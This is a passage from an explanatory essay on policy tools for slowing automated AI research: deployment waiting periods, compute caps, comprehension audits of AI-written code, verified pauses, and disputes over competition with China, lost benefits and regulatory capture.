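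A waiting period needs a clear starting date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a company send an independent auditor a hash of each model version it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights, so the auditor can later check that the company is using the version it registered. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find.

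annawang's design also addresses companies that improve their models in many small steps. Suppose the rule applies to models at least 20% better than before, and a company makes a series of 5% improvements. If regulators compared each version only with the one just before it, the rule would never apply. annawang would compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the fourth small step would trigger the rule. In an emergency, the auditor could let the company use one named version early, for instance to stop another AI that was already causing damage.

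The company could keep training a model during its waiting period. annawang decided against blocking training because improved methods would pile up during the block, and the company could apply them all at once when it ended. Overseers might then face one large jump instead of several small ones.

### Limits on computing power

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company may use to make its models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, far longer than the waiting periods would. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. Most of the computing power freed by a cap could go to customers and safety research.

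*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) offers a formula for roughly estimating the effect, in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves 23% of the research computing power, and 0.23^0.45 is about 0.52, so progress is roughly half as fast. If task length slowed in proportion, its doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 6.9. The slowdown could be greater because AI researchers also run on the restricted chips.

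A percentage cap loses its effect as companies buy more chips. If a company's stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, like the worldwide stock, 15% of it will be as many chips in about 15 months as 64% is today. Regulators who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the absolute amount.

Tadepalli also argues that a compute limit would affect much of the recent acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic to AI. But faster researchers can test more ideas, which gives a company a reason to buy more computing power for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that less than half of the speed-up was due directly to AI. The estimate depends on how Anthropic responded to having faster researchers, but it suggests that overseers could slow the loop considerably without restricting the models.

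### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a review that depends on what researchers understand. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and studies it without telling the team. The auditor then calls a meeting at short notice, perhaps 90 minutes long, in which the people responsible explain the work. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

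The team must thoroughly understand the work's design, what the code does, and why they made their main decisions. They also need a good general grasp of the results and the analysis. Nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the field can't do that yet. Different people can cover different aspects, but each important aspect needs someone who already understood it when the team approved the work, which is why the auditors give little time for preparation.

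There are three grades. A team that passes carries on, and a team with gaps in less important areas gets a deadline for closing them. If a team fails, it stops developing the work, and the company pauses every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place while it does. A team that misses the meeting is treated as having failed until the meeting takes place.

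Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction f of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if 5% would. A small audit program can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but would often miss a single dangerous project, unless the auditors have other evidence of where to look.

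Bodkin and colleagues studied 224 organizations with open-source AI projects to find out whether people still examine AI-written code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed code changes showed traces of AI. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024.

The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed fairly steady, at about 80% for changes without signs of AI and typically eight percentage points lower for changes with them. That gap disappears if every contributor counts equally. For the 42 accounts that submitted very large numbers of changes, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its 2024 level for changes without signs of AI and 36% for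 changes with them.

People seem to be spreading a fairly constant amount of attention over much more code. If contributors write 2.8 times as much and receive 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments rises by only about 30%. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code is better or that automatic reviewers catch the small mistakes first.

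Companies may review less than open-source projects do. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. If a laboratory could adopt only work that its staff understood, their reading speed would limit how quickly gains fed back into research. The audits would then slow the loop most when AI output grew fastest. That would also mean giving up a lot of progress, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competing companies may be tempted to weaken the audits.

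### Coordinated pauses and verification

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. The signatories were therefore asking for a means of slowing down that governments could use later, not an immediate halt.

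Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

In the feedback model, a pause doesn't change R, so growth can continue at its earlier rate once research restarts. A six-month pause adds a single delay of at most six months, while a waiting period adds time to every generation. If chips keep accumulating during the pause, the company also restarts with about 1.8 times as much computing power as it had before. A pause is most useful when overseers need a fixed amount of time, for example to complete an investigation or introduce a lasting rule.

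Anthropic says it would expect to join a verified pause. The parties would first have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have verified arms agreements before, including a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but building the methods and the trust took decades. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and data centers have many legitimate uses. Some people doubt the offer is sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed.

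Waiting periods need verification too. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that the easiest way around almost any limit on research is to do the forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors. He proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen, in a fuller version of the compute proposal, describe a database that records every job, including its chips, user, model and data. An auditor could search it for capability research that used a model still in its waiting period.

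Dean and Larsen concede that basic records would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could secretly use 21%. By Tadepalli's formula, its software progress would be about 16% faster than the cap allows, which is tolerable.

The same error could defeat a waiting period, because a new model might produce a valuable idea in a few minutes on very little hardware. The exemption for safety work creates a similar problem, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it better at research. Embedded evaluators who can read the model's conversations would be more likely to notice such cases than auditors who count chip hours.

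### Rivals who don't wait

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Häggström notes that Amodei supports a wait of 60 to 90 days as a rule for everyone but won't adopt it without guarantees from competitors. Häggström argues that a company at risk of destroying the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever the others do. This is persuasive only if a delay at one company delays that outcome, which is doubtful while several companies are within months of each other. A law that binds them all would largely solve the problem within one country.

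A waiting period would not bind China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day wait would set American companies back two to five months, using up a large part of that lead but probably not all of it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows without an international agreement.

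Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power, and this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, because extra chips then provide extra researchers as well as extra experiments. If American companies used 15% of their computing power for capability research and Chinese companies used 64%, the American companies would still be using about twice as much. Parrack acknowledges that the advantage could weaken if export controls failed or if China pooled its chips and the United States didn't.

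A domestic slowdown might also slow Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project points out that these companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, a technique called distillation, and could steal algorithms or whole models. If American models improve more slowly, they have less to copy. The effect is weaker on companies that make their own discoveries.

### Gains that spread between companies

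Burtsev's model shows why slowing one company may not slow the field. In the earlier example, two companies with an R of 0.7 each gained another 0.4 from the other, for a combined R of 1.1. If the first introduces strict reviews that lower its own R to 0.5, but ideas pass between the companies as before, the combined R is still 1.01. If both introduce such reviews, it falls to 0.9 and the extra progress fades.

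Waiting periods have the same weakness. Suppose the feedback delay is half a year and every gain a company uses must first go through that company's 60-day wait. If both companies wait, the limiting growth rate falls by 25%, but if only one does, it falls by about 14%. A voluntary wait at Anthropic would therefore slow growth even if nobody joined, though by less than an analysis of Anthropic alone would suggest.

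Companies could reduce the spread by keeping their methods secret, which would lower the combined R. But secrecy also hides the evidence that outsiders need to detect an acceleration. Governments could avoid this trade-off by applying the same limits to every leading company and giving inspectors access to what the companies don't publish.

Willison quotes a very different proposal by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard says that, by definition, the frontier then can't advance, and that no company gains too much power. But the frontier would advance as soon as someone else used the top model to build a better one. The rule would also spread gains widely, which could speed up the field. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down. His concern about concentrated power applies to any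 rule that lets a company keep its best model to itself.

### Lost benefits and regulatory capture

Slower research also delays any benefits AI would bring. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears a permanent loss, because investment drives much of the present progress and might be hard to restart once investors lost confidence. A pause would then become a long AI winter.

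This objection is stronger against a pause than against a waiting period. Under Amodei's rule, a company could still earn revenue during the wait by selling a new model to hospitals and drug companies. A compute cap might lower prices, because more chips would serve customers. Future models would still arrive later, and a delay of a few months could determine whether someone with a fatal illness survives.

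Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether it is better to take computing power for safety research from customers or from capability research. In his model, giving safety research some of the customers' share early on lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. If Gan is right, slowing down adds little once safety research has enough computing power. But his model treats safety as knowledge that accumulates with research, and a slowdown could still help if the main problem is that overseers need months to notice an acceleration and respond.

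The charge of regulatory capture is that Anthropic wants rules that serve its own interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit the company, partly because they would require competitors to adopt practices it already follows. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent while they sit among much better paid employees whose jobs they might want. He says bank supervision is effective because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

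Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this. It would let states pass stricter laws than the federal government and keep companies that follow the rules liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) approves of both features in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A waiting period also restricts the company with the most capable models more than it restricts small competitors, so it is an unlikely way for a leader to shut them out. The length of the period is more open to suspicion, because Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and would have an interest in keeping any legal minimum short. An agency with access to the evaluators' findings could set the length instead, and extend the period if the feedback delay shrank.
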